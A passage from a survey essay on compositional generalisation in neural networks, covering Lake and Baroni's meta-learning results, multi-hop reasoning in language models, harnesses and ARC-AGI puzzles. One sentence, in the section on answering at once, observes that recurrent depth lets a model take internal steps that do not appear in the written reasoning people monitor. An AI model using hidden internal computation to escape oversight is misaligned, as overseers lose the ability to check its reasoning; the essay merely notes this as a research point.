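The failures inside the range are more damaging. Goodale and Mascarenhas used Lake and Baroni's own program to write 100 random queries in the original test language, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The most systematic network was right every time on 51 queries, some of the time on 24, and never on 25. On one query, accuracy ranged from 16 per cent when yellow was the new colour to 62 per cent when green was, although the colours are arbitrary. Brenden Lake suggested in correspondence that they shuffle the study examples, in case the original order had caused the errors. Accuracy on this query then rose from 46 to 64 per cent, but it still depended on the colour.

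Willkomm and colleagues devised the most informative test. Their study examples demonstrated two rules. Rule $f$ swaps the material on either side of it, and rule $g$ keeps that material in order. The network reproduced all the examples and answered every chain of the form $fff$ correctly, but it got no chains of the form $fgf$ right, although they are the same length. Most of its wrong answers were what $fff$ would have given. When Willkomm and colleagues asked for the two steps separately, first the inner part and then the outer rule applied to the correct inner result, the network got both right 98.8 per cent of the time.

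This is a failure of localism in Hupkes and colleagues' sense, and nothing in the query lies outside the training range. Lack of practice probably plays a part, since more than three quarters of the training queries apply at most one rule. Similar evidence comes from *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies Lake and Baroni's method to visual puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues report that removing two-step combinations from its training cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87 to 21 per cent. But a network that needs practice with each kind of combination has learned something weaker than the rules, which would allow it to combine them without practice.

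Neither group tested people on the new queries, so these failures don't show that people would do better. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would, and that is hard to dispute for "four times". It is less obvious for a chain of three made-up rules, because people made errors on a fifth of Lake and Baroni's easier queries.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that the dispute was never about behaviour, since no test score can provide the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. That is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, but it would make even a flawless network irrelevant. On the separate question of what networks learn from training, Lake and Baroni's result does count against the strongest form of the critics' view, because ordinary gradient descent produced a network that treats words as replaceable without having built-in symbols. In these experiments, however, it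 has not produced a network that can reliably combine two rules just from knowing each of them.

### Scale and coverage

These networks were tiny by current standards, but making this particular one larger did not help much. Willkomm and colleagues doubled the width of its layers and gained about two percentage points.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained standard networks on families of tasks, each built by combining a few modules from a shared stock, and tested them on combinations left out of training. Increasing the data and the network size was enough for the networks to generalise to these combinations, provided that the training tasks covered the space of possible tasks well enough. They also proved that for a broad class of such families, the number of units a network needs grows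 only in proportion to the number of modules. With 20 modules that can each be present or absent, there are over a million tasks, so a network that stored every task separately would need far more units. The proof is further evidence that networks can represent compositional structure, and the experiments are evidence that training can find it.

Other results fit this only if both conditions matter. *COGITAO* (2025) tested the effect of model size on visual puzzles that combine several transformations of a grid. Increasing the size from 1 million to 25 million weights did not significantly improve performance on new combinations. But the number of training examples stayed at 100,000, whereas Redhardt and colleagues also increased the data. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which pretrained language models translated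 sentences into formal queries. When the models were trained further on the task, larger ones did no better than small ones on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When the models were only given examples in the input, larger ones did better, but smaller models with further training still did better than these.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) think such results conflict because the way researchers divide the data between training and testing often decides the outcome. Their tasks are chains of simple operations on a string of six letters, such as sorting it or keeping only its vowels. Sorting "orange" and then keeping the vowels gives "aeo", and so does keeping the vowels and then sorting. These two chains give the same result on every string, so a network that has learned one of them as a single operation can answer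 the other without combining anything.

To remove this shortcut, they used six random substitution codes, each of which replaces every letter with another. Different chains of these codes almost always produce different overall substitutions. They compared *direct* transformers, which learned to write only the final string, with *step-by-step* transformers, which learned to write the result of every operation in the chain. The direct models learned to apply the training chains to new strings, but they scored exactly zero on new chains, even chains of just two codes. In this they resemble Evans's speaker who learned the meaning of each sentence separately. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

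With the ordinary string operations, Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test chains had an equivalent in the training data. Direct models got 4 per cent right when no test chains had an equivalent and 70 per cent when all of them did. A larger pretrained model, Gemma 3 with a billion weights, showed the same pattern after further training. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as new only if it performs a new function, and that some earlier successes of direct models may not have been compositional.

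The second factor they identify is coverage, meaning how evenly each operation appears in each position. For chains of length $k$, they measure the mismatch between training and test as

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_i q_j(i)\,\log\frac{q_j(i)}{p_j(i)}$$

where $p_j(i)$ and $q_j(i)$ are the shares of chains that have operation $i$ in position $j$, in training and in the test. If every operation is equally common in every position in both sets, $D_{\text{pos}}$ is zero. If "sort" comes first in a tenth of the training chains but half of the test chains, it contributes $0.5 \log 5$ to the sum for the first position. Accuracy fell steadily as this mismatch grew, for step-by-step models as well as direct ones. Step-by-step models also did badly on chains much longer or shorter than those they had trained on.

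This is hard to reconcile with a fully general rule, since someone who knows how to sort letters can do it at any step. But the step-by-step models combined operations in orders they had never seen when the mismatch was small and the shortcut was removed. They had to learn each operation separately enough to use it in a new sequence, though they didn't have to discover that the task has steps, because they were given the intermediate results during training.

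The direct models' score of zero is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' success, because the tasks, amounts of data and model sizes all differ. Together, the results suggest that good coverage is necessary for generalisation but not always sufficient. When each operation needs the result of the one before, a network may also need a place to record that result.

### From small networks to large ones

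Successes in small networks trained from scratch are better evidence about large models than failures are. A failure may be due to the position encoding, training length or range of examples, as the history of COGS shows, and large language models differ from these networks in all three.

Language models also get far more varied practice. Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining on text works as a kind of meta-learning. A long document often introduces a name or a term and then uses it in new sentences, so learning new meanings from context helps a model predict the next word, much as it helps a network in Lake and Baroni's episodes. Experiments with small networks support this idea. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network that had practised on many tasks could infer rules about colours and animals from a few examples and apply them to pairs that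 the examples left out. Like people on the same task, it also learned better when examples of one kind were grouped together.

The suggestion is plausible, but early evidence that ordinary text is enough was mixed. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to transform English sentences. For example, making a sentence passive and then turning it into a question changes "The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot" into "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?" Without the intermediate sentence, the model usually got most of the words right but rarely the whole sentence. Giving it the intermediate sentence improved its performance on new pairs of transformations.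 Each pair had only about 500 examples, though, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from small additions to a trained model than about what such models can do in general.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether their finding about equivalent chains carries over to real programs. They trained the same Llama model further to predict the output of short programs. The model improved substantially when this training included other programs that do the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just associating names with answers. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that real programs differ in too many ways for this experiment to isolate the cause of the improvement.

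*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests models without holding out any combinations, since a pretrained model's training data may already have included them. Each model receives all 16 cases of a small task, in which a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 points, and has to write a program that produces the grids. Each letter controls its own four points. A program that states what each letter does scores 100, and one that only lists the 16 cases scores 0.

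OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for scattered points. The four versions are equally compositional and differ only in how easy the parts are to see. On the scattered version, the model's programs were almost always correct, but they just listed the data. The instructions asked only for a program that reproduces the data, so a list was a legitimate answer. The scores therefore measure what the model tended to do more than the best it could have done.

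## How language models combine facts and operations they already know

Researchers often ask a large language model two simple questions, and then a third that requires both answers. They use this method because hardly anyone can tell which combinations of facts are new to the model. If the model answers the simple questions correctly but gets the third wrong, it knows both facts but has failed to combine them. The results bear mainly on the claim that training does not find compositional structure, and they depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to write down its intermediate steps.

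### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term *compositionality gap* in 2022. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Press's group asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models kept failing combined questions whose separate steps they could answer. The gap is the share of such failures:

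$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions with both steps and the combination right}}{\text{questions with both steps right}}$$

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test of 20 two-step questions, one of which asks for the capital of Hamlet's country. The unstated middle item, called the *bridge entity*, is Denmark. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 20 first steps and all 20 second steps correctly, but only 12 of the combined questions. Its gap was therefore 1 − 12/20, or 40 per cent. Models of this size typically erred by giving the bridge entity, "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen", as if they had stopped after the first step. The same model got 14 right when the combined questions were worded differently, so any measured gap depends partly on phrasing.

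Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in much larger models. Their tasks include finding the birth year of a book's author and translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. Each model saw ten pairs of inputs and outputs, then a new input. The table gives the gap over four of these tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion weights | 72% → 39% |
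| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion weights | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models do better, but the benefit shrinks as models grow. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion weights than with 70 billion. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of intermediate steps before answering, and o4-mini's gap was by far the smallest. OpenAI has not published how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

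The gap also grows when there are more steps to combine. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in a public test by whether a model could answer every separate step. Their counts for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 work out to a gap of 41 per cent on two-step questions and 59 per cent on both three-step and four-step questions.

### Two routes to an answer

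A correct answer to a two-step question does not prove that the model took two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens to look for the bridge entity, the answer to the first step, inside a small Llama 3 model as it answered. The last operation in a language model turns the activity of the top layer into a score for every word, and the logit lens applies the same operation to a middle layer. The result shows which words would score highest if the model answered from that layer.

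For some tasks, the bridge entity showed up clearly. When the model went from "bogus" to "auténtico", for instance, "authentic" rose to the top of the list in the middle layers before the Spanish word replaced it. For other tasks, there was no detectable trace of the bridge entity, as when the model went from the film *Cape Fear* to 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born. In 82 per cent of individual answers, the bridge entity was either near the top of the list or far down it.

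Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the choice of route depends on how the model's word vectors are arranged. For each task, they looked for a single vector $d$ such that

$$v_{\text{answer}} \approx v_{\text{input}} + d$$

for as many examples as possible. The better one vector served a whole task, the weaker the sign of the bridge entity, and this relationship accounted for about two thirds of the variation between tasks. The model apparently takes a direct route where its vectors already provide one. Neither route was much more accurate than the other.

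The direct route doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. It is a real regularity, since one vector works for many inputs, so the model has not simply stored each answer. But it is not composition, because nothing in it corresponds to the two functions, and a model that relies on it could not swap in a new second step. The logit lens can miss information that a model holds in another form, so some apparently direct answers may have passed through the bridge entity undetected. That is less likely because Khandelwal and Pavlick got much the same results with a different decoding method and a causal intervention.

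If a model worked through a question one step at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the items that depend on it. Liu and colleagues saw this order in two-step questions, but in four-step questions the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and the later layers pick out the relevant one. This would explain why a model can have learned every fact in a chain and still give the wrong answer.

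### Why two known facts can fail to combine

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the failure. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another by one of 200 relations. They trained a small, eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on 273,600 two-step questions. Each question gives an entity and two relations, as in "Barack, wife, year of birth", and the model must produce the final entity directly.

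One fact in twenty was isolated, meaning it appeared in training only by itself. The rest were practised, meaning they also appeared inside two-step questions. Zhang and colleagues then tested the network on new pairs of facts in every combination of isolated and practised. The last column of the table is for a modified network they built later.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Layers used twice |
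|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network thus learned to combine facts, even when the first fact had appeared only on its own in training. But it could use a fact as the second step only if that fact had been part of a combination in training.

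The network soon answered the two-step questions in its training set almost perfectly, but it still failed on new pairs of the same facts. Its accuracy on new pairs began to climb only after much more training, and then reached 100 per cent. This delayed generalisation is known as *grokking*, and it also occurs in small networks that learn clock arithmetic. A network can memorise its examples first and learn the general solution long after its score on those examples has stopped improving, so researchers who stop training when that score levels off would wrongly conclude that the network can't generalise.

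Zhang and colleagues used a causal intervention to find out what changed in the meantime. Their experiment used meaningless symbols, but an equivalent question would be when Barack's wife was born. By layer 5, the network has used "Barack's wife" to form a representation of Michelle. The researchers replaced this with the representation of Michelle from a different fact, such as one about Malia's mother, and checked whether the answer was still 1964. Early in training the swap usually made the answer wrong, so the network had a separate representation of Michelle for each context. Later the swap worked, and its success rate rose together with the accuracy on new pairs. Representations from isolated facts became interchangeable last, at about the time when the network began to answer correctly on pairs that started with an isolated fact. Replacing the representation with random noise made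 the answers wrong, so the network does rely on it.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can form a concept in the relevant sense. The network learned one representation of an entity, which it reached by different paths and used in a further inference. The training data linked the Michelle in one fact to the Michelle in another only by using the same symbol for both.

The failures with isolated second facts have a different cause. When the network answers the simple question of when Michelle was born, its lower layers look up the year and its upper layers only convert the result into an output. Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing the upper layers with a single table of weights, which reproduced those layers' work almost perfectly. In the two-step question, the lower layers have to find Michelle first, so the upper layers must look up the year. They can do this only for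 facts that two-step training made them store. The network stores an isolated fact only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the fact is needed.

If that explanation is right, a network that uses the same layers for both steps should not have the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the question in effect passes through one block of layers twice. Accuracy on the failing pairs rose to 97 and 84 per cent. But with a Llama-style design, accuracy on two isolated facts was only 54 per cent. On natural-language questions about real entities, it was 66 per cent for the original design and 62 per cent for the Llama-style one.

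Changing the data can work as well as changing the network. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept a standard eight-layer transformer but also showed it every fact in a second format. This format put a meaningless placeholder before the fact, so that the fact's relation took the position of the second relation in a two-step question. After the usual delay, the network learned to combine isolated facts with full accuracy, whereas without the new format its accuracy had stayed near zero. This worked only if the practised facts also appeared in the new format, apparently because they connect the format to the two-step questions. Without two-step questions about practised facts, the network failed on all pairs. The result shows that the standard architecture was not the obstacle, although the experiment used only 200 entities.

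Other changes to the data are much less effective. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text also contained two-step statements, such as when a person's friend was born. For the other people, the models correctly answered up to 97 per cent of simple questions but only 1 or 2 per cent of two-step questions. None of the nine kinds of additional training text changed this, nor did making the model six times as large.

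The main model's best accuracy for people with two-step statements was 76 per cent. This may partly reflect recall, since the training text had already linked these people to their friends' details, and accuracy on three-step questions about them stayed near 1 per cent. Models trained only on text that always named the friend scored 2 per cent, even though such text spells out the reasoning. Models trained on sentences that left out the friend's name scored 54 per cent. Evidently, the models learned to combine facts without stating the intermediate step only from examples that required it.

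These experiments support a limited version of the claim that training does not find compositional structure. An ordinary transformer that has to answer immediately learns rules for combining facts that work on the facts it has practised combining but often fail on others. This is a failure of systematicity much like the one with "jump" on SCAN. However, the remedies do not require symbols. The most principled remedy is to use the same layers twice, so that the model can apply one operation wherever it is needed, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from rules.

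### Answering at once

Large language models have had far more varied training than these small networks, so they might not have the same weakness. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this by teaching new facts to already trained models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They invented 693 triples, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing. The training included two-step questions about 450 of the triples, but only the separate facts for the other 243.

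When the models were asked where Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could write out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 triples. Both facts in these triples were isolated, in the sense used in the eight-layer experiment, and the large models failed as the small one had.

The same models succeeded when Balesni and colleagues put the two facts in the same training document or in the question itself. The models could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The second step here uses a familiar fact, who created Python, which the original training text may well have used in many combinations. The small network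 also succeeded when its training had used the second fact in this way.

Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into the layers above them, so that each would be available in the right order. This should have helped if the only problem were that facts sit in the wrong layers, but the model still failed to combine them. Perhaps the upper layers learned to retrieve facts about Hay from her written name, and could not retrieve them from the representation that the lower layers produced by looking up Russ's spouse. The swapping experiment suggests that two such representations of the same thing can be quite different until a network has had enough training to make them similar.

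Balesni and colleagues conclude from this that tests with invented facts can underestimate a model, because training on a few hundred triples is very different from how it learned everything else. Tests with real facts can overestimate it, because the first item and the answer may have appeared together in its training text. To avoid overestimating models, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discard questions for which that could have happened. Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, since few texts would mention the actress and the host country for the same reason.

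Researchers can also write questions that combine facts in ways too arbitrary to have been written down before, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. When models had to answer such questions without written reasoning, GPT-4 got about 10 per cent right with two steps and 4 per cent with three, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 46 and 18 per cent. Gemini's scores rose to 60 and 34 per cent when the question was followed by filler, a string of numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. On four-step questions, Gemini was close to chance.

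Later models can clearly carry out more steps without writing them out, although accuracy still falls as steps are added. In one test, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, answered correctly in all of 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 per cent. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital furthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70 per cent and Sol zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20 per cent and Sol zero.

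Astra may have improved partly because of the same remedy that worked in the small network. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it passes its internal activity through the same layers more than once. OpenAI's researchers responded that they had limited how far the model does this. Astra also differs from earlier models in other ways, so we cannot credit the improvement to repeated layers alone. Recurrent depth also makes a model harder to monitor, because the steps it takes inside the network do not appear in the written reasoning that people check.

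Language models need a great deal of training to combine two facts even unreliably. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights and one or two trillion tokens of good-quality text. Each test prompt gave the birth years of three people, followed by three sentences that each matched another person's birth year to one of theirs. For example, Bob might be born in the same year as Ann, and the models had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models didn't need to recall any from training. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best 8-billion-weight transformers were right about half the time, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts.

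Balesni and colleagues' models could combine facts in a prompt, so more training of some kind does produce the ability. Their Llama 3 model had as many weights as Allen-Zhu's largest but was trained on about fifteen times as much text, and they also trained it on two-step questions. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple reasoning examples into the training text early, because models seem to learn this skill so slowly from ordinary text.

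These figures support the claim that networks need far more data than people do, since a child could answer the question about Bob. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because a child can say "Ann" to herself and then think about Ann, while the model had to produce the year in a single pass.

### Long calculations and compounding errors

Written reasoning removes that restriction. Once the model has written "Hay", it only has to answer a simple question, and it no longer needs the second fact in its upper layers. This is why models could combine Balesni and colleagues' invented facts in writing, even though they scored at chance without it. The explanation also fits the results from step-by-step transformers, which applied letter codes in new orders.

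Long chains bring a different difficulty. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability

$$P = p^n$$

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products, before any addition. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each product right would get all 100 right only 37 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance, it would do so 90 per cent of the time.

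In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues made multiplication a well-known example in this debate. They argued that transformers match pieces of calculations seen in training instead of carrying out a general procedure, and that errors compound as problems grow. Compounding errors cannot show that the general procedure is missing, because even a person who knows the school method makes slips and is more likely to get a long multiplication wrong than a short one. A procedure with $n$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, gives the right answer about $p^n$ of the time. Accuracy that falls much faster than this once the numbers are longer than those in training would be better evidence, since a general procedure should be no less reliable on the fortieth digit product than on the fourth.

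The compounding argument also assumes that errors go uncorrected. If a model detects and redoes nine out of ten of its wrong steps, an error rate of 1 per cent per step falls to roughly 0.1 per cent, and a hundred-step calculation that would have failed most of the time succeeds about nine times in ten. A model with a calculator or a programming language can skip the digit products. The formula therefore fairly describes a model that writes out a long calculation without checks or tools, but it doesn't limit what a system built around a language model can do.

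Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, say that current models can solve superhuman tasks, but still cite Dziri and colleagues' work among the evidence that models are unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Both can be true if a model does well when its training covered the combination, or when it can break the task into steps that its training covered.

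### Judging the structure of sentences

Critics have also looked for missing structure in how models handle language. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, gave 26 prompts about English to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. They conclude that deep learning is reaching a limit in compositionality that more computing power will not easily overcome.

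In the first few prompts, the model correctly identified who "they" refers to in short sentences and labeled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" grammatical (dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs). Murphy and colleagues then replaced "dog" with the invented word "glart" and added an extra "glarts" at the end. The model labeled the result grammatical. It did the same with three extra words, and gave a sentence structure that did not match the words in the prompt. This is probably their most telling example, because someone who could apply the structure of the "dog" sentence to any noun and verb would notice the leftover words.

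The model was also poor at breaking rules on request. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a grammatical one with a strange meaning, as though that were the same thing. Given a list of 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 that Murphy and colleagues class as ungrammatical, but also three of the five they class as grammatical.

Some of these errors are less damaging than they seem. The model wrongly rejected "John likes Mary's picture of himself", but many English speakers would reject it too. It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on reflection, but people tend to accept such sentences too, which is why linguists call them illusions. Murphy and colleagues have no human scores for comparison and describe the study as preliminary. Repeating each prompt three times gave similar results, so the errors were not due to chance.

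Most of the prompts also ask the model to talk about grammar, which is a different skill from using it. Many fluent speakers could not draw a syntactic tree or compose a sentence whose error depends on the structure of the previous sentence. The "glarts" example suggests that o3-mini lacked a fully general rule for nested clauses, but it is weak evidence about deep learning in general because it concerns one small model from early 2025. Testing the prediction about a wall requires a series of models.

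### Composition through a harness

Much practical work with language models now uses a *harness*, software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated calls. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied whether a model can learn to use a harness to combine its skills. In the most successful design, which they call a Recursive Language Model, a long text stays in a file that the main model never reads in full. The main model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the results.

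A task might require sorting thousands of short entries by topic and then answering a question about the totals. If the list is long enough, a model that reads it all at once receives an input unlike any in its training. In the harness, each call receives only a few entries, as it would for a short list, and the program counts the results. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab describe each such call as locally in distribution, meaning that its input resembles the network's training data even when the full list does not.

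They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on short versions of six tasks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores rose on both the short and long versions. Without a harness, the same model often learned the short versions faster but improved much less on the long ones. Training on one subject also helped with others that need the same kind of procedure. For example, practice at finding texts with a similar writing style made the model better at finding similar mathematics problems.

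One harness let the model write programs but not call other models. It did well when code alone could solve the problem, as in following links through a network, but struggled when each piece needed judgement. Another harness gave the model helpers but no way to call them from a program. There the model often learned habits that worked on short texts but failed on long ones, such as reading a fixed number of sections or writing out long lists itself instead of using code.

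Whether such a success counts against the critics depends on which part of the system does the composing. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab say the composing happens in the text and programs that pass between calls, and they call such harnesses neurosymbolic. A program that loops over a list works for ten items or ten million, so the system is close to the hybrid that Marcus recommended in 2022. Without the harness, the same model trained on the same short tasks did not generalize nearly as far, which supports his view of networks.

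However, nobody wrote the programs. The network learned through gradient descent to break a task into similar parts, select a question for each part and produce a procedure that does not depend on the text's length. The contrast with the fixed number of sections shows that this is a real achievement, because training can also produce a plan that only works for short texts. The researchers supplied a setting that made the better plan easy to find, but that is much less help than the worked decompositions that people wrote for the SCAN prompts.

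It is probably fairest to judge written reasoning and harnesses differently. When a model writes out its steps and rereads them, the same weights produce every step, and the text only stores them. A person who multiplies on paper is still doing the multiplication, so this kind of success counts as the network's own and is evidence against the claim that training does not find compositional structure. When a Python interpreter runs the loop, the network deserves credit for the plan but not for carrying it out reliably at any length.

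This division narrows the original complaint. Trained networks can find and write down a compositional procedure, and they can follow one step by step. They are much less reliable at applying one within a single pass to facts that appeared only separately in training.

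## Puzzles whose rules are new to the solver

To solve a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, the solver has to work out what a few examples share and which details don't matter, then apply the result to a case that looks different. This is close to forming a concept and using it, so these puzzles test concept formation more directly than a task the network has practised. By contrast, a language model that works out where someone's spouse was born already has the concepts of spouse and birthplace, and only the combination may be new. The puzzles are still only a partial test, because most of their rules are new arrangements of ideas the solver may already have had, such as "inside", "largest" or "same colour".

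### Matrices and Bongard problems

The first large tests of this kind for networks imitated Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. The solver sees a three-by-three table of pictures with the last one missing and picks it from eight options. In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind had a program write over a million such puzzles, called Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM. A rule might be that the number of shapes increases along each row. Their main network answered 62.6 per cent of new puzzles from the same source correctly. When the test puzzles used values outside the training range, such as new sizes, it scored 17.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

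RAVEN, a similar set of 70,000 puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, contained a shortcut. A program made each wrong option by changing one property of the right one. If the right option is a large black triangle, the wrong ones might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square, so most options are large, most are black and most are triangles. A solver can therefore find the right option without looking at the table, by picking the one with the most common value of every property. Sheng Hu and colleagues trained networks on the options alone, and one network still got more than 90 per cent right. With better-balanced options, the same networks scored about chance. High scores on the original RAVEN are therefore poor evidence that a network found the rules.

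The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred visual puzzles in 1967. In each Bongard problem, six pictures on the left share a property that the six on the right lack, and the solver has to state it without any answer options to compare. In an easy one, the left side has triangles and the right side quadrilaterals, whatever their size or position. In harder ones, the solver must first decide how to describe the pictures, for instance whether a ring of small circles is many circles or one ring. This illustrates Husserl's point that things are similar only in some respect. But Bongard's problems and their solutions have been in print for half a century, so a language model may have memorized them.

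### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed a test with hidden puzzles to go with a new definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For tasks that a system learns to do equally well, a simplified version of his formula is

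$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of} \;\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from anything the system has encountered. A chess program that needs millions of games to reach master level is highly skilled but rates poorly on this measure. In Chollet's terms, if networks need far more data than people, they are less intelligent.

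His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI. It is designed to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by assuming only *core knowledge*, such as the idea that objects persist, basic geometry, "inside" and "outside", and counting. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second with every cell correct.

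One puzzle from the public training set has green cells on a black background, and black cells enclosed by green turn yellow in the output. In its smallest example, six green cells, joined only at their corners, surround two black cells. This example also fits the rule that a black cell turns yellow when it has green above, below, left and right. Later examples rule that out because they contain larger enclosures, where many of the cells that turn yellow are next to other black cells. Turning every black cell near a green one yellow is also wrong, since black cells outside the shapes or inside shapes with a gap stay black.

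The rule that fits every example is to fill enclosed areas with yellow. It applies regardless of the size, number and outline of the shapes, as an abstract rule should. A short program can also carry it out by starting at the edges of the grid, spreading through neighbouring black cells, and colouring yellow any black cells it hasn't reached.

### From 20 to 91 per cent

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or filling a shape. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score was still only 33 per cent at the start of 2024 but then rose to 55.5 per cent. Much of this gain came from test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's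 reasoning model o3-preview passed 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

Larger models and more training text had helped little by themselves. Language models that answer without written reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the competitions.

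Version 2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, many of which involve several steps in sequence or depend on context. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 in version 1. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. NVARC, the winning team of 2025, scored 24.03 per cent. In December 2026 the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams had passed 85 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

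Most of the successful systems repeat a cycle that Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. A language model proposes a program $p$, the system runs it on the puzzle's examples, and the model revises the program until

$$p(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every example } i$$

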